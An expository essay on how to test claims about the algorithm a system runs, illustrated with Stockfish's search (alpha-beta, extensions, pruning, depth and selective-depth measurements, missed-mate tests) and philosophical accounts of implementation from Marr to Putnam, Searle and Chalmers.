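# Testing claims about a system's algorithm against measurements of the machine that runs it

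## Levels of description, and how a chess engine looks at each

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. People can describe it in different ways that are all true. A player preparing for a tournament may say that the engine finds the best move. Its programmer may say that it searches 20 plies deep and extends forcing lines, where a ply is one move by one player. An engineer with an oscilloscope on the circuit board would describe voltages. The programmer's statement is an *algorithmic claim* because it attributes a procedure to the machine, not just outputs. Researchers make similar claims about trained neural networks, for example that a network "looks ahead" in chess. A procedure can't be observed directly, as a voltage or a move can, so testing such a claim requires knowing how the different kinds of description relate to each other.

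### Marr's cash register

Most discussions of the question start from David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

At the *computational level* one asks what the device does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer pays for them together or in two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. On Marr's account, only addition meets these conditions, however the machine writes its numbers.

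The *algorithmic level* describes how the device does it, including the representation it uses and the steps that turn input into output. A register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. It could also use binary digits. The choice matters because decimal notation makes powers of ten easy to spot and powers of two hard to spot, while binary notation does the reverse.

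The *implementation level* is the physical device, such as the wires and transistors of a cash register. A child who adds column by column on paper may be following the same algorithm with a different implementation. Marr also describes a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many devices can run the same algorithm. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a person choosing the option with the highest expected value. The person might calculate all the values, follow a rule of thumb, or imagine a few outcomes and average them.

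The looseness makes algorithmic claims hard to test. A correct total on the receipt doesn't show whether the register worked in decimal or binary. Behaviour still provides some evidence because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio rejected their first algorithm for stereo vision as an account of the brain mainly because of experiments on human perception, but they kept the computational theory behind it unchanged. Marr was much warier of inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, at least when researchers had no clear idea what information the system has to represent.

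### A chess engine at the three levels

Consider Stockfish, a free and open-source chess engine far stronger than any human player. At the computational level, it maps a position to a good move, and it does so to win, as the rules of chess define winning. In principle the rules also determine which moves are best, but no engine can work that out for an ordinary middlegame position, so Stockfish approximates. According to the OECS entry, it is still an open question how closely an algorithm must match the function described at the computational level, but for chess engines the match can only be approximate.

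At the implementation level, a processor carries out machine instructions, such as loading a number from memory, comparing two numbers, jumping to another instruction, or storing a result. No single instruction is specific to chess. At the algorithmic level, which lies in between, the engine searches a tree of possible moves.

The search needs an *evaluation function*, a rule that scores a position without trying any further moves. Scores are traditionally measured in pawns, with a queen worth about nine. (Stockfish's developers now rescale its scores so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, calibrated on games the engine played against itself.) In the small tree below, scores are in pawns and positive numbers favour White. White has three moves to consider, and Black has two replies to each.

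```
White to move
├── A  develops a knight
│      ├── a1   +0.2
│      └── a2   +0.5     Black prefers a1, so A = +0.2
├── B  queen takes a defended pawn
│      ├── b1   −8.0     (Black takes the queen)
│      └── b2   +1.0     Black prefers b1, so B = −8.0
└── C  rook to an open file
       ├── c1   +0.4
       └── c2   +0.6     Black prefers c1, so C = +0.4
```

The rule *minimax* produces the right-hand column. Black picks the reply with the lowest score and White picks the move whose worst case is highest, so the engine plays C. The same rule works for a tree of any depth. The engine scores the last positions and passes the scores upward, taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum where White does.

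*Alpha-beta* search gets the same answer while scoring fewer positions. Suppose the engine has finished with A, which guarantees White +0.2. It turns to B and finds that the reply b1 gives −8.0. Black can already make B worse for White than A, so the engine skips b2. In total, it scores five of the six final positions. If it had started with C, which guarantees +0.4, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each and scored only four. Alpha and beta are the scores that each side has already secured elsewhere in the search, which the engine uses as bounds. The engine can skip more positions when it tries good moves first.

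That is one reason for *iterative deepening*. The engine searches the whole tree to depth 1, then to depth 2, then to depth 3, and so on until its time runs out. The number of the current round is the *nominal depth*, which appears on the user's screen as "depth". Repeating the shallow rounds is useful because the engine uses the results of each round to choose which move to try first in the next.

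A shallow round can also put the wrong move first. At depth 1 the engine scores the positions directly after White's move, say +0.3 for A, +1.0 for B and +0.5 for C. B scores highest because White has won a pawn and the round ends before Black can take the queen. An engine that followed these scores in its next round would try B, then C, then A, and would have to score five positions, one more than if it had begun with C. *Quiescence search* deals with this by continuing to try captures past the nominal depth until none is worth making. *Quiescent Search* (2026), a blogger's walk through the Stockfish code, describes the steps. The routine first evaluates the position as it stands, on the assumption that the side to move may decline every capture and "stand pat". If that score reaches the upper bound, the routine returns it. Otherwise it becomes the score any capture has to beat, and the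 routine calls itself again after each promising capture, at depth 0, −1, −2 and so on. In the example, Black does better by taking the queen than by standing pat, so B drops to −8.0 at depth 1. The second round then starts with C and scores only four positions.

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Playing C and later A gives the same board as playing A and then C, if Black makes the same reply in between. Engines therefore keep a *transposition table* of positions already searched, with the score and the best move found for each. *Variable Depth Search*, Marsland and Björnsson's history of methods that vary how far a program looks ahead, describes how the table grew with cheap memory until it also became the most powerful means of ordering moves.

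Even after all this, the tree is too big to search in full. The starting position has 20 legal moves, and later positions usually have more. Stockfish's developers estimate that an engine that examined every move could not get past depth 8, maybe 10, even at millions of positions per second. Real engines get deeper by searching some moves more than others.

*Pruning* drops a move altogether. The best-known method is the null move, in which the engine lets one side pass. If that side still scores above the bound after its opponent has moved twice in a row, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, and the engine abandons the branch after a shallow check. This reasoning fails in zugzwang, where every move makes the mover's position worse, so programs switch the method off in endgames. Marsland and Björnsson measured its effect in Abyss'99, a program for Chinese chess, on 50 test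 positions. At 8 plies the program took 10.5 times as long without the null move, and both versions solved 64% of the positions.

A *reduction* is milder. The engine searches an unpromising move to less than the full depth and returns to it only if the result is surprisingly good. In an *extension*, the engine searches a move deeper than the nominal depth. The Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for engine programmers, lists checks, recaptures, advances of passed pawns and positions with one legal reply among the usual triggers. Extensions counter the horizon effect, in which an engine that is about to lose a piece gives pointless checks that push the loss beyond the last ply it examines. In the Abyss'99 tests, extensions for checks and for single legal replies raised the share of solved positions at 8 plies from 64% to 86% and roughly doubled the running time. Those results come from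 one test suite for a game other than Western chess, but extensions typically improve accuracy along forcing lines while using time that the engine could have spent elsewhere.

Checks and recaptures are easy to recognise, but a *singular extension* has a more general trigger. The engine searches a move more deeply when that move is much better than all its alternatives. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* page, the idea dates from a 1986 computer tournament, where the programs Bebe and Lachex entered a long sequence in which each side had only one good move at every turn. Neither program could determine who would come out ahead until Bebe turned out to be lost. Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu published the method in 1988.

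The engine cannot tell that a move is singular without also searching the alternatives. It searches them to a reduced depth to check whether any comes within a set margin of the best move. If none does, the best move is singular, and the engine searches it again more deeply. Suppose the margin is half a pawn. In Black's position after B, capturing the queen is worth 8.0 to Black, so the engine checks whether b2 reaches 7.5. It does not come close, so the capture is singular. White's move C is not singular, because A is only 0.2 below it. The test adds work, since the engine must now search b2, which alpha-beta had allowed it to skip. In the version that Marsland and Björnsson print, if the move's score falls by the margin or more in the deeper search, the program removes the move from the list and starts again with the others.

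They found little evidence that singular extensions help in games between computers. Stockfish 1.6 adopted a restricted form in 2009, which tests a move only if the transposition table already records it as good enough to reach a bound. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Rybka, thought this was apparently the main reason for that version's jump in strength. His comment was an informal forum remark about a different variant, so it does not contradict the earlier finding. Because the variants differ, "this engine uses singular extensions" can describe several different procedures.

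With all these techniques at work, most branches end early and some run far past the nominal depth. Stockfish's developers measure the combined effect with a branching factor, the number of positions visited raised to the power of one over the depth. For Stockfish 15.1, it falls to about 1.5 at high depths. At depth 50, that means about 640 million positions, compared with about 10⁷⁴ in a full tree with 30 moves per position. The reduction comes from both alpha-beta cut-offs, which never change the result of a search, and pruning, which can. The developers concede that Stockfish overlooks some short checkmates, even at high depths, that plain minimax would find much sooner.

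### Why three levels are too few

The description of Stockfish went straight from search to machine instructions, skipping the source code, which most people would want to inspect first. It also left out the circuits that run the instructions and the transistors that make up those circuits. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, made this objection in general form. One can explain a single computer's behaviour through its logic gates, its machine-language program, its Lisp or Pascal program, or the accounting task it performs. The number of levels has to be discovered for each system, and a framework should not fix it at three in advance.

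What counts as implementation then depends on where one starts. The parts that carry out a procedure may themselves be pieces of software with procedures of their own, and McClamrock pointed out that an algorithm's basic steps can run on another "virtual machine" instead of directly on hardware. In a chess engine the regress looks roughly like this:

| Who is asking | The procedure | What implements it |
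|---|---|---|
| Chess programmer | Alpha-beta search with extensions | Functions in C++ source code |
| Compiler engineer | The C++ program | Machine instructions |
| Processor designer | The machine instructions | Circuits of logic gates |
| Circuit designer | An adder made of logic gates | Transistors |

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) reached the same view by considering neural networks in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. Their example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Its image-processing network is an implementation detail when DQN is described as a whole player. But someone studying that network by itself can ask what it computes, by which procedure, and on what hardware, so all three levels appear again within the lowest one.

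To repair Marr's account, McClamrock kept its three questions and let people ask them at every layer: what the structure is, what its parts contribute to the system around them, and what carries out its basic steps. He also separated two changes of view that Marr had treated as one: a change of grain, from larger parts to smaller ones, and a change of context, from what a part is in itself to the role it plays. The instruction "store the contents of register A at the address in register X" might set the carry digit of an addition at one point in a program and append a letter to a line of text at another. In a chess engine, it might save a score in the transposition table or update the count of positions visited. The instruction is the same each time, so a record of instructions alone would not reveal which job it was doing.

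Context also governs what an observer thinks worth measuring. Somebody who took a computer for a radio transmitter, in McClamrock's example, would carefully record the bursts of interference from its transistors and ignore the difference between the voltages for 0 and 1. And a higher-level description has to be close enough to what the parts really do. An adder that overflows only above 10^1,000,000 is for all practical purposes an adder, and one that overflows at any number above 7 probably is not. McClamrock doubted that any general rule says how close is close enough. The doubt matters for chess engines, since a programmer who says that the engine "uses minimax" has idealised away most of the pruning. (What has to hold between a machine and an algorithm before the one implements the other is a question of its own.)

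### The dispute over the framework

Some researchers would drop Marr's levels altogether. Pillow (2024) argues for doing so in neuroscience in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*. His first complaint is that Marr put the computational level above the others and told researchers to start there. Marr thought that studying perception through neurons alone was like studying bird flight through feathers alone. Pillow replies that Marr's own theory of vision, which began at the computational level, was a dead end in computer vision, while people who simply recorded from brains found things that no theory of the task had predicted, such as grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around.

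Pillow also denies that the levels can be separated in a brain. If the pattern of connections *is* the computation, as many who model the brain with networks believe, then it makes no sense to study the algorithm first and the wiring afterwards. He sees deep learning as further support, because an artificial network's layout and training rule often determine what it can compute. He also finds the number three arbitrary, since Marr and Poggio had four levels in 1976 and Poggio later arrived at seven. Pillow thinks a recurrent network, one that feeds its own output back in as input, could sit at any of Marr's levels, depending on how one frames the problem.

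Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, had defended the framework some years earlier against other critics. They read the levels as kinds of analysis, not layers of ever smaller parts, with each explaining something the others do not. In their reading, the computational level explains why the system's function suits its environment, and the implementation level identifies the parts. The algorithmic level explains how the organisation of the parts produces the result, and the same explanation can apply to many different sets of parts.

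Bechtel and Shagrir take their example of such a design from cell biology, where two components each inhibit the other. John Tyson and his colleagues modelled this loop and showed that, over a wide range of settings, it can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and turns off only when the signal has dropped much lower. The result holds whichever molecules the two components are. A biologist who knew every molecule in one cell but not the design could simulate that cell, but would have to start again with the next one. Alpha-beta search is a design in the same sense, because the argument that b2 cannot matter once b1 has scored −8.0 does not depend on the programming language or the chip. Bechtel and Shagrir accept that the levels constrain one another, and that some algorithms will not run on the parts available.

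The two sides differ little about ordinary programs. Pillow grants that separating the levels makes sense for digital computers, where a student can learn the sorting problem, then several algorithms that solve it, before considering hardware. His complaint about ranking the levels concerns how to do research, and one can accept it while still asking whether a given engine extends checks. The disagreement matters more for trained networks, because nobody chose an algorithm and then built a device to run it. It is therefore an open question whether a network has a clean algorithmic description at all. McClamrock's version of the framework allows that a system could turn out to have no algorithmic layers.

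### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it to the next layer. In the simplest design, every unit in a layer multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.5, −2 and 1.5, a unit that receives 1, 0 and 1 passes on 2.0. If it receives 1, 1 and 0, the sum is −1.5 and it passes on 0. The numbers that units pass on are the network's *activations*. They vary with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

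Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. The word "algorithm" can refer either to this training procedure or to the procedure that the finished network uses to get from a chess position to a score. People wrote the training procedure, and anybody with the code can read it, but the finished network's procedure is a product of training that nobody wrote down. Hamrick and Mohamed mean the learning method when they assign an algorithm to DQN, whereas a claim that a network looks ahead is about what the finished network does.

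Stockfish contains both hand-written and learned parts. Programmers wrote its search, so the rule for extending a singular move can be found in the source code. Its evaluation function is a small network, called NNUE, which an ordinary processor can run in less than a microsecond. Other engines, such as Leela Chess Zero, use much larger networks that need graphics processors, as Stockfish's developers note, and combine them with a different kind of search. In either case, the code for running the network tells the machine to multiply, add and move on to the next layer. Replacing the weights with random numbers would leave that code unchanged but remove what the network has learned about chess. Whatever it has learned about exposed kings or trapped bishops is spread over many unlabeled weights, so a researcher who wants to know its procedure has to work it out from the weights and activations.

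## What a claim about search depth says and predicts

Anybody can read the code of Stockfish's search, but a one-sentence description of that search can still be ambiguous. When the display shows "depth 20", most users will say that the engine has searched 20 plies deep. That could mean any of the following:

- *Full-width reading*: the engine followed every line of play for 20 plies, skipping only those that alpha-beta had proved irrelevant to the result.
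- *Counter reading*: the engine finished round 20 of iterative deepening.
- *Longest-line reading*: at least one line that the engine examined was 20 plies long or longer.
- *Average reading*: the lines that the engine examined were 20 plies long on average.

In a program without pruning, reductions or extensions, these readings of depth are nearly the same. Stockfish's developers call depth "a perfect thing" in such a program, because the program has seen everything up to that depth. Once a program treats moves unequally, the readings differ. If half of its lines stopped after 5 plies and the other half after 35, the average would be 20, although no line stopped at that depth.

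Stockfish's own documentation supports only the counter reading. The glossary *General terms* defines depth as the counter of the deepening loop and says it has "no simple connection" to the depth actually searched. It also says that the deepest lines usually run quite a bit further. A user who takes "depth 20" to mean a full-width search to that depth is therefore making a much stronger claim than the developers do.

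The counter reading is also the hardest to get wrong. It predicts that the engine goes through rounds 1 to 19 before round 20, and very little else, since each programmer decides how much work a round contains. Uski, in *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?*, reported that Stockfish reached depth 50 from the starting position in ten minutes on an old processor, while most other engines got to between 30 and 40. Another forum member replied that a huge depth is easy to reach if one adds enough pruning and doesn't care whether it hurts the search. Rybka, for years among the strongest engines, showed low depths. (Some users thought its figures were false, which is a separate problem.)

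### Selective depth

Many engines print a second number, the *selective depth* or "seldepth", so a display of 7/9 means nominal depth 7 and selective depth 9. UCI, the protocol engines use to communicate with chess interfaces, defines it only as "selective search depth in plies", as Garms pointed out in *UCI*. Programmers have interpreted that definition differently, so the number may not measure the longest line, even though it appears to.

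Garms's engine Onno recorded the greatest depth reached at any time during a search, excluding quiescence search. Stockfish at that time printed the length of its *principal variation*, the sequence of moves it expects if both sides play their best, which could be shorter than the nominal depth. *General terms* now defines seldepth as the depth of the deepest principal variation line. A programmer in *calculating seldepth* (2019) contrasted that measure with the one used by engines that count the whole search, including quiescence. Tinker prints three numbers, with the quiescence search separate. Tinker's author says that even the ordinary depth is an estimate for Leela Chess Zero, because Leela doesn't search in rounds.

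Two versions of a small engine called Rustic show how much the definition matters. Vanthoor, who wrote the engine, explains in *seldepth* that his counter kept the most recent line to exceed the nominal depth instead of the longest. A depth-8 search from the starting position displayed a selective depth of 9 before he fixed this and 26 afterward. The engine visited 112,472,885 positions both times and chose the same move with the same score, so the fix changed only how it recorded selective depth.

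Selective depth can even be smaller than nominal depth. Uski's *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11* gave Stockfish 19 a position in which White has a full army against a king and queen. Stockfish announced mate in 11 and displayed 51/24, a nominal depth of 51 and a selective depth of 24. The claim "51 plies deep" is true here if it refers to the depth counter. If it refers to the longest line, the display doesn't support it, but it could still be true because Stockfish's selective depth leaves out lines away from the principal variation.

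### How many positions a full-width search needs

The full-width reading makes a numerical prediction. Suppose every position has b legal moves and the search goes d plies deep. Plain minimax scores every final position, and there are b^d of them. Alpha-beta needs fewer, and Knuth and Moore proved in 1975 how few it needs if it always tries the best move first:

```
plain minimax:                   b^d
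alpha-beta, perfect move order:  b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1
```

The brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in one term and down in the other. Each term counts the positions needed for half of a proof. To show that White can get at least a certain score, the engine needs one good move at each of White's turns but must consider every reply by Black. To show that White can't get more, it must consider every White move but needs only one good reply to each. The formula subtracts 1 because the line in which both sides play their best is counted in both halves. In the previous section's small tree, with three White moves and two replies to each, the first half requires both replies to move C, and the second requires one reply to each of A, B and C. One position is common to both, so the total is four, which is how many positions alpha-beta scored when it began with C.

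At a depth of 10 with 35 moves per position, a typical figure for the middlegame, plain minimax scores about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ positions, while alpha-beta with perfect move ordering scores 105,043,749.

*Useful data*, a page of measurements by Stockfish's developers, lists how many *nodes*, or positions visited, each version needed to reach each depth from the starting position. Stockfish 17 finished round 20 after 631,058 nodes. If every position had only 20 legal moves, as the starting position does, a full-width search to that depth would have to score at least 2 × 10¹³ positions, over 30 million times as many. Uski measured Stockfish 19 at about 3.5 million nodes per second on six processor cores. At that speed, the full-width search would take more than two months, while 631,058 nodes would take about a fifth of a second.

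The transposition table saves work that the formula doesn't allow for, and engines differ in what they count as a node, but both matter less in shallow rounds. At depth 3 the minimum is 20² + 20 − 1 = 419 final positions. Transpositions could roughly halve it, since White can usually play the same two moves in either order. Stockfish 17 had visited only 76 nodes by the end of round 3, including those from rounds 1 and 2, so it was already skipping moves that alpha-beta alone would have had to search.

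None of this counts against the longest-line or average readings. A few hundred thousand nodes can include many lines of 20 plies if the tree is thin enough. Testing the average reading would require a record of where each line stopped, which engines don't normally print, and a decision on whether the quiescence search is part of the line. Stockfish's developers write that most branches end "really early", and the programmer Richard Delorme remarked in *calculating seldepth* that neither displayed number has much to do with the average depth reached. Both statements make an average of exactly the nominal depth unlikely, but neither is a measurement of it.

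### The effective branching factor

The branching factor from the previous section, nodes^(1/depth), is also called the *effective branching factor*. It is the number of moves per position that would give a uniform tree the same node count. For Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, the rounded factor of 1.5 implied about 640 million nodes at depth 50. *Useful data* reports 1,093,863,142 nodes, which gives a factor of 1.516. Raised to the fiftieth power, the rounding difference becomes 450 million nodes. With either total, plain minimax at 35 moves per position could not complete ply 6, which alone has 1.8 billion positions. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta could complete depth 10 but not depth 11.

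Stockfish 17, the latest version in the table, is two major releases behind Stockfish 19, the current version in September 2026. It needed 422,735,554 nodes to reach depth 50, a factor of 1.488 per ply. Node counts have fallen over the long run, and Stockfish 10 needed about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49. But the decline isn't smooth, since version 16.1 needed more nodes for depth 50 than either 16 or 15.1. Each entry also comes from a single search of a single position.

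The effective branching factor is an average over a very uneven tree, so it doesn't mean the engine tries one or two moves at every position. It is calculated with the nominal depth as the exponent. It falls when an engine prunes more, but it would also fall if a programmer made the depth counter advance by two after each round. It can't show how deep an engine really looks, because the calculation relies on the displayed depth being correct.

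Some programmers prefer to compare successive rounds. In the forum discussion *EBF definition problem in chess wiki*, H. G. Muller argued that the most useful quantity is the ratio of the number of final positions at one depth to the number at the previous depth. The two methods can give considerably different results. Stockfish 17's node total grew about tenfold between depths 40 and 50, or 26% per round, while the overall factor of 1.488 corresponds to 49% per round.

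Ratios between rounds can also provide evidence about the algorithm. In plain minimax, each extra ply multiplies the work by b. In perfectly ordered alpha-beta, the formula predicts alternating large and small steps, because each extra ply multiplies only one half of the proof by b. With b = 35, going from depth 2 to 3 multiplies the final positions by 18, and going from 3 to 4 multiplies them by less than 2. In *Effective branching factor question*, niel594 listed ratios of 10.66, 1.57, 8.07, 1.64, 14.17 and 2.01 for depths 3 to 8 in his own engine, and thought the pattern might be a bug. The large steps fall on the odd depths, as the formula predicts. His engine also used null moves and reductions, so the sizes do not match those for a pure alpha-beta search, but plain minimax does not predict the alternation.

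### The missed-mate test

Checkmates allow a test that doesn't depend on how an engine counts nodes. A forced mate in five takes nine plies, five by the winner and four by the defender. A full-width search must find it by depth 9, because by then it has followed every defence to the end. This prediction assumes that the engine recognises checkmate as soon as it occurs. Some programs recognise it only when they could capture the king, two plies later, so a tester has to know which convention the engine follows. A premise that an algorithmic claim needs to yield a measurable prediction is called a *bridging assumption*.

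Users regularly find that an engine is late to report a forced mate. In the Lichess forum thread *Analysis issue*, a player describes a position where Stockfish announced mate in seven at depth 23, although there was a forced mate in five. Such reports vary in quality. In *Analysis missing mate in 5 on depth = 18?*, another player complained that a website's engine had missed a mate in five at depth 18, but someone who repeated the analysis saw the mate at depth 17 or 18 and suspected that the website had been slow to refresh.

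A mate in three from September 2024 is better documented, since several people ran engines on it and posted the output. Black has a rook, a knight and two pawns against a rook and a pawn, and mates in five plies. In the thread *Mate in 3* (2024), Brunetti used Fruit 2.1, an old engine from which he had removed all selectivity. The Stockfish runs come from Martan and the opening post in the same thread.

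| Engine | Nominal depth when it showed the mate | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1, full-width | 5 | 7,138 |
| Stockfish 17, Martan's run | 42 | 54,363,201 |
| Stockfish 17, opening post | 48 | about 1,426,000,000 |

The full-width program found the mate exactly when predicted. Stockfish found it only after its depth counter was far past 5, and in Martan's run the selective depth had reached 83 by then.

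The position also shows why. After two quiet moves by Black, White's rook stands where it prevents two different checkmates. White's king and only pawn can't move, so the rook has to leave its square, which allows one of the mates. If White could pass, there would be no mate. A search that relies on the null move will therefore tend to score White as safe and abandon the line, which is the zugzwang problem again. Brunetti blamed the delay on null moves together with various combinations of extensions and reductions, though he thought these techniques excellent for ordinary games. Black wins this position easily without the quick mate, so missing it matters little.

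Stockfish can also be late to find shorter mates. The forum user Ajedrecista composed a mate in two, three plies long, that Stockfish 17 solved only at depth 25. Robert Nurnberg's note on a change to Stockfish, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026), has figures for 61 positions with a forced mate one to four plies away. A full-width search would solve all of them by depth 4. Before the change, even in a mode meant for finding mates, Stockfish needed an average nominal depth of 10 for the 40 mates in two, and 24 for the slowest. It found the quickest at depth 1. A mate in two takes three plies, so in that case the engine had searched further than its depth counter indicated.

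The missed mates refute the full-width reading for these engines and positions, assuming that the mate is real and the displayed rounds did finish. One clear miss is enough, since the reading covers every line. A mate found on time is much weaker evidence for that reading, because a selective search may happen to keep the right moves. The misses are consistent with the counter reading, as Stockfish may well have completed 42 rounds. They are also consistent with the longest-line reading, which Martan's selective depth of 83 supports, and with the average reading, since a search can miss one line whatever the average length of the others.

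Games provide a statistical version of the same test. Stockfish's MultiPV setting makes it report several of its best moves instead of one. A full-width search to a fixed depth would examine every relevant line to that depth, so also finding the second-best move couldn't improve the choice of the best. *Useful data* includes a tournament at a fixed depth of 18, with about 30,000 games for each setting. The version that reported two moves was 46 rating points stronger than the version that reported one, equivalent to scoring about 57% against it. With five moves the advantage was 64 points. The extra work evidently finds things that an ordinary depth-18 search misses. With a fixed amount of time, the two-move version was 97 points weaker, because the extra work takes time away from the main line.

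### Forcing and quiet positions

The programmer also claimed that the engine "extends forcing lines". This claim's predictions are easiest to see in a simple engine that searches every move and adds one ply whenever a side gives check. Suppose White has a forced mate in five in each of two positions, and all five of White's moves are checks in the first position but only the last is in the second. Without extensions, the engine would need depth 9 to find either mate. With them, each check adds back the ply it uses, so in the first position only Black's four replies reduce the remaining depth. The engine needs one more ply to begin the final check, so it finds this mate at depth 5. It still needs depth 9 for the second mate, because the eight plies before the final check all use up depth. At nominal depth 5, then, the engine should find the first mate and miss the second, although both are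 nine plies long.

Real engines make this contrast less clear because they reduce moves as well as extending them. If an engine extends a check by one ply but reduces the same line by three plies elsewhere, the line ends short of the nominal depth. The claim that the engine extends checks is still true, but it implies only that the line goes further than it would have without the rule. Comparing forcing and quiet positions can therefore suggest that an extension rule exists, but a better test is to run the same engine on the same positions with the rule on and off.

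Marsland and Björnsson did this with Abyss'99, the Chinese chess program from the previous section. At 8 plies, extending checks alone raised the share of solved positions from 64% to 80%, while the program visited 26% more nodes and took 39% more time. With the check extension, the program solved 62% at a nominal depth of 6, nearly as many as the plain version solved at 8, so the extension was equivalent to about two plies of nominal depth on those 50 problems. The gain would probably be smaller in quiet positions, which have fewer checks to extend, but the published figures don't separate quiet positions from the rest.

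Nurnberg's change to Stockfish was a similar experiment, but it altered both the extensions used in mate searches and futility pruning, which drops quiet moves when the position already looks too bad for them to help. On the 40 mates in two, the average number of nodes fell from 402,441 to 20,068, while the average nominal depth fell only from 10 to 9. With a limit of a million nodes, the new version found 3,700 mates in a collection of 6,554 positions, up from 3,202. In an older collection of 280 long mates, it found 128, down from 165. The altered rules affect which mates the engine finds, but whether it finds more or fewer depends on the positions, and the effect can't be attributed to extensions alone.

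Quiescence search creates a further difficulty because it follows captures past the nominal depth, even in an engine without extensions. Vanthoor printed every step of a depth-1 search in which Rustic reached ply 7. In one line, White promotes a pawn to a queen with check. Rustic adds a ply for the check, Black's bishop takes the queen, and the quiescence search continues to ply 7. In another, White promotes the same pawn to a knight without giving check. Rustic adds no ply, but the bishop takes the knight and the quiescence search still reaches ply 7. In a second position with many possible captures, a quiet pawn move led to a line at least 16 plies long, also at nominal depth 1.

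A large selective depth in a sharp position is therefore weak evidence that an engine extends checks. A better test uses checks that capture nothing and leave nothing to capture afterwards. If the engine's quiescence search ignores such checks, only an extension should take the line past the nominal depth.

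## When a machine counts as carrying out an algorithm

A chess engine that extends checks has to track whether a king is in check and how many plies it has left to search. Measurements of the processor give voltages, so anyone testing the claim that it runs this algorithm needs a rule such as "these eight voltages, read as a binary number, are the remaining depth". The *implementation map* is the full set of such rules, and it matches states of the machine to states of the algorithm. With a wrong map, a tester reads the wrong voltages and may reject a true claim. Philosophers have worried more about accepting false claims, because someone with enough freedom in choosing the map may be able to make any claim come out true.

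### Matching states to states

The least demanding view is now called the simple mapping account. Hilary Putnam proposed it in the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if some map takes its physical states to the computation's states and the transitions correspond. If the computation goes from state s1 to state s2, a system in a physical state that maps to s1 must go into one that maps to s2. The map usually sends many physical states to one computational state, since a voltage can vary continuously and a bit has only two values.

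The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a rock in the sun. The rock warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. Suppose a computation flips a bit at every step, giving 0, 1, 0, 1. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock has performed this computation.

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam turned this kind of example into a general argument against a view of the mind that he had once defended. Setting aside a technical premise about the continuity of physical fields, it has three premises:

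1. An object carries out an automaton, a device with a finite list of states and rules for moving between them, if some map matches their states and transitions as described above.
2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because changing influences from its surroundings, such as the gravity of moving bodies, act on it like a clock.
3. Any collection of physical states, however miscellaneous, may count as one state of the automaton.

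Suppose an automaton goes through states A, B, C and back to A. We can divide a minute of the rock's existence into four intervals. By the second premise, no total state of the rock occurs in more than one of them. The third premise allows us to count everything that happens in the first and fourth intervals as A, everything in the second as B, and everything in the third as C. By the first premise, the rock has then carried out the automaton. The same method works for any number of steps. Stockfish's search from a given position to a fixed depth takes no further input once it has started, so the rock would also have carried out that search.

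John Searle reached a similar conclusion by another route in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argued that a program is a pattern of symbols and steps with no particular physical form. No physical property makes something a symbol, in his view, so a voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. He also claimed that a large enough object contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them has the structure of any given program. He said the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor. He concluded that the program an object runs depends on an observer's interpretation and is not something anyone could discover about the object.

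If either argument succeeded, the claim "this engine extends checks" would be as true of a rock as of Stockfish, and no measurement could count against it. Searle is right that people assign the symbols, but that doesn't make every assignment equally good. Both arguments work only if a machine counts as carrying out an algorithm when it matches the algorithm on a single run.

### What the machine would have done

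The rock does not carry out the algorithm, because its states would not follow the same sequence in other circumstances. A rock at temperature T cools in the evening, so the state called 0 doesn't always lead to the state called 1. Even in the morning, the sun causes the change, not the rock's own temperature.

Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, replied to Searle that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The mapping from machine states to computational states must therefore also be right about transitions that the machine did not make but would have made from other states. Suppose a chess engine is said to search one ply further when a move gives check. It must add the ply after a check, and it must also be true that it would have left the ply out if the same move had not given check.

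Getting these alternatives right still isn't enough. In a later paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers showed that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. The dial is any part that stays where somebody sets it. Each setting gives the object a different history, and a map can pair these histories with what the automaton would do from each of its starting states.

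His solution was to require matching parts as well. He described a computation's state as a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the machine. In a chess engine, the list would include the position, the remaining depth, alpha and beta. The algorithm specifies what happens if the remaining depth changes while the position stays the same, so it must be possible to change the part for depth without changing the part for position, and the machine must then produce the specified result. This makes a lucky match much less likely. Ten parts with two values each have 1,024 possible combinations. A map between whole states can have a separate entry for each combination, chosen to fit, but a map between parts has only ten simple rules, which must be right for all the combinations.

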